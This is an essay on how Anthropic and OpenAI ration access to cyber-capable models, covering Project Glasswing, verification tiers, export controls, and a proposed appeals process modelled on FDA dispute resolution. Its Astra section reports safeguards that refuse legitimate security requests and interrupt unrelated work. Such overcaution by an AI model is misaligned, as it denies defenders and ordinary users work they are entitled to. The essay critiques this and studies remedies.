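In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds and exploits software flaws with little human help. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders fix their software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners.

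*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compared the launch to OpenAI's promotion of GPT-2, but the evidence of danger was much stronger this time. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

Withholding Mythos Preview disadvantaged organisations outside the programme, which had no close substitute. The model scored 57.2 on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 and Anthropic's best public model 38.1. Commey's test is whether people can get a similar capability elsewhere. By that test, Anthropic was delaying nearly every defender it left out, but it was also delaying attackers, who had no close substitute either.

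Anthropic chose the recipients. In June it added about 150 organisations, mostly where it thought a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a reasonable way to ration access, but it favours large organisations. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would need such tools. It said it could not yet give everyone access to the model because, as far as it knew, no developer had good enough safeguards.

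European banks were among those without access to the model. The European Commission wanted them to be able to test their defences with it, amid concern that American firms would learn of weaknesses first, according to Banking Exchange's *EU Presses Anthropic For Access To Mythos As Cyber Concerns Grow*. Supervisors could order banks to test their systems, but European law did not guarantee the banks access to the model, according to ActuIA's *AI & Banks*. Anthropic instead agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, according to Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026).

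SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO received access in June. Political pressure may have helped, though Anthropic might have admitted them anyway. IAPP reported that OpenAI had also offered the Commission access to one of its own models, so competition gave some of those left out another option. A small bank or a volunteer maintainer could not have applied the same pressure or expected a similar offer.

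The US government, by contrast, opposed Anthropic's earlier plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported Anthropic's reply that "compute is not a constraint". The larger expansion in June followed several weeks of work with the government and others.

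The government then used export controls to suspend all access to Mythos 5, the next version. It later let Anthropic restore access for some US organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The government, the most powerful outside objector in this case, could therefore cut off even the chosen partners, while those who wanted wider access could only ask for it.

Anthropic has since made access much easier to request. Under its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), individual researchers and open-source maintainers can apply for the lowest of three tiers, which includes the newer Mythos models. Anthropic aims to decide those applications within two days. Anyone it refuses can apply again after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. Reapplying helps someone who sent the wrong document, but the program doesn't promise review by anyone more senior than the first reviewer.

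Anthropic also found an alternative to releasing or withholding the model. In August it began letting business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 through a security product that returns a list of flaws and suggested fixes. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explained that misuse is much harder because customers can't instruct the model directly. Someone who objects to withholding can ask for this kind of limited access, which is easier to grant than a full release.

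### Astra's strongest cyber functions

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra widely in September 2026 but limited its advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers it had selected. It said access would then expand through Daybreak Blue, the lower tier of its programme for vetted defenders. It acknowledged that the safeguards would at first cause more friction than it ultimately wanted and could interrupt legitimate work unrelated to security. The safeguards therefore burdened ordinary users as well as defenders.

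By November, members of Daybreak Blue could still use Astra only with its standard safeguards. OpenAI reserved the version that refuses fewer security requests for the higher tier, Daybreak Red, which is open only to approved organisations, with a few exceptions. An independent researcher could get fewer refusals on some less capable models. OpenAI was working on bringing the version of Astra with fewer refusals to Daybreak Blue, but its help page gave no date.

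Applicants who fail verification have little recourse. OpenAI says its support staff cannot override the decision or give details of the checks behind it. Applicants can try again if the website offers another attempt. In an earlier forum thread, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a user quoted a reply saying that verification "does not support retries or appeals".

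OpenAI also removed some individuals' access to Daybreak Blue because of a technical problem. It apologised and told them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), one user described losing access this way after more than a month, then failing the new check. OpenAI may have had a good reason for rejecting the user, but the user had no way to find out.

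OpenAI has good reason to keep its checks secret, because explaining them in detail would help an impostor pass next time. But it could have a second person review a disputed refusal without telling the applicant how the checks work.

### Equal standing for both kinds of objector

The companies' reporting channels, their agreements with evaluators, SB 53 and the EU's AI Act mainly concern danger or broken rules, so they are poorly suited to complaints that a model is being withheld needlessly. OpenAI could fix this in its own policy by expanding its definition of a safety concern to include the harm people suffer from not having a model.

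Withholding a model can cause serious harm. A hospital may leave a flaw unpatched because its software supplier couldn't get the model that would have found it. Anthropic limits Mythos 5.2's advanced biology functions to vetted scientists. If it wrongly turns a researcher away, patients may wait longer for a treatment, and they would probably never know about the mistake. Because such mistakes are hard to detect, there is good reason to listen to people who say one has harmed them.

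Withholding also concentrates power. Whoever picks the first 50 users of a model like Mythos Preview decides whose software flaws get fixed first, and the company that builds the model keeps its own access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access. Such a board could also reassure testers who fear losing access if they publish unflattering results.

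The main argument against giving these objections equal standing with objections to release is that a company can usually end a delay but often cannot undo a release. In 2022 Stability AI tried to release its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in stages, but the weights leaked 12 days after it first offered access on its own servers. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that such a leak also makes supervision much harder because a supervisor no longer has a single company to work in. By contrast, Anthropic widened access from about 50 chosen organisations to open applications in six months.

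The argument that a release can't be undone is strongest for published weights. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update, though it can't take back an attack that someone has already planned with the model's help. Delay can also cause irreversible harm. If criminals break into a hospital's computers and steal records while it waits for access to a model, getting the model later won't recover those records.

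Commercial pressure is another reason to give more protection to people who object to a release. Sales staff and customers already argue for release, and executives have strong reasons to listen. OpenAI considers sales of defensive cybersecurity a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026). But this pressure mainly helps people who can pay. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program brings in no revenue. Anthropic has offered credits and donations to open-source projects, but it decides who gets them.

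People who object to withholding a model should probably have the same right to a reasoned answer as people who object to releasing one, but not the same power to affect what happens while they wait. Someone who objects to a release may need a short pause, because the answer could otherwise come after the model is out. Someone who objects to withholding can usually wait two weeks for a reply, and should not be able to force a release while the company considers the objection.

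### Drug makers' appeals

The FDA gives drug makers a formal way to challenge excessive caution. A company can appeal a decision to the supervisor of the employee who made it, according to the FDA's *CDER Formal Dispute Resolution*. The company can also ask for an outside advisory committee to consider a scientific dispute, and the FDA must explain in writing if it refuses to consult one. For most drugs, the agency has to answer 90% of appeals within 30 days, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

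Drug makers usually lose their appeals to the FDA's drug centre. From 2003 to 2014 the centre reviewed 140 appeals and granted 23, or 16%, according to figures quoted in *Formal Dispute Resolution* (Torrente and Kaur, 2018). In fiscal years 2011 to 2014 it granted 5 and denied 55, a success rate of about 8%.

These figures may understate how much appeals achieve. Torrente and Kaur argue that a company can benefit from an appeal it formally loses. Citeline's *Tired Of Winning?* gives the example of Agile Therapeutics, which lost two appeals over its contraceptive patch. Lawyers who advise on appeals have an interest in making them seem worthwhile, but a reviewer can plausibly uphold a refusal and still tell the company what evidence would change the decision.

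The success rate also can't show how often the FDA wrongly refuses a drug. Companies may appeal weak cases when a lot of money is at stake, and may accept some mistaken refusals to stay on good terms with the agency. They can also raise disputes in other ways that are generally confidential, according to Sidley's *Sponsors Push Back Against FDA Rulings*.

Still, the process seems manageable. Companies use it only about ten times a year, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA Dispute Resolution Process Invoked About 10 Times Annually*, and a failed appeal doesn't put an unproven drug on the market. This process and the one Ellis Unger used against the approval of eteplirsen let people challenge the FDA for being too cautious or not cautious enough.

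The comparison with AI is imperfect because a regulator is stopping a drug maker that wants to sell, while an AI company that withholds a model is refusing to sell its own product. Patients can't use the FDA's process to make a company sell them a drug, so the process is no precedent for forcing a developer to release a model. It is a closer precedent for letting a developer challenge a government restriction, such as the export controls on Mythos 5.

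But AI companies could offer the people they exclude parts of the procedure, especially review by someone senior to the first decision-maker, a deadline and a written answer. They would probably get far more than ten appeals a year, since thousands of people might want a powerful security model. A company could start with cases where it made a technical mistake, or where the applicant maintains software that many others depend on.
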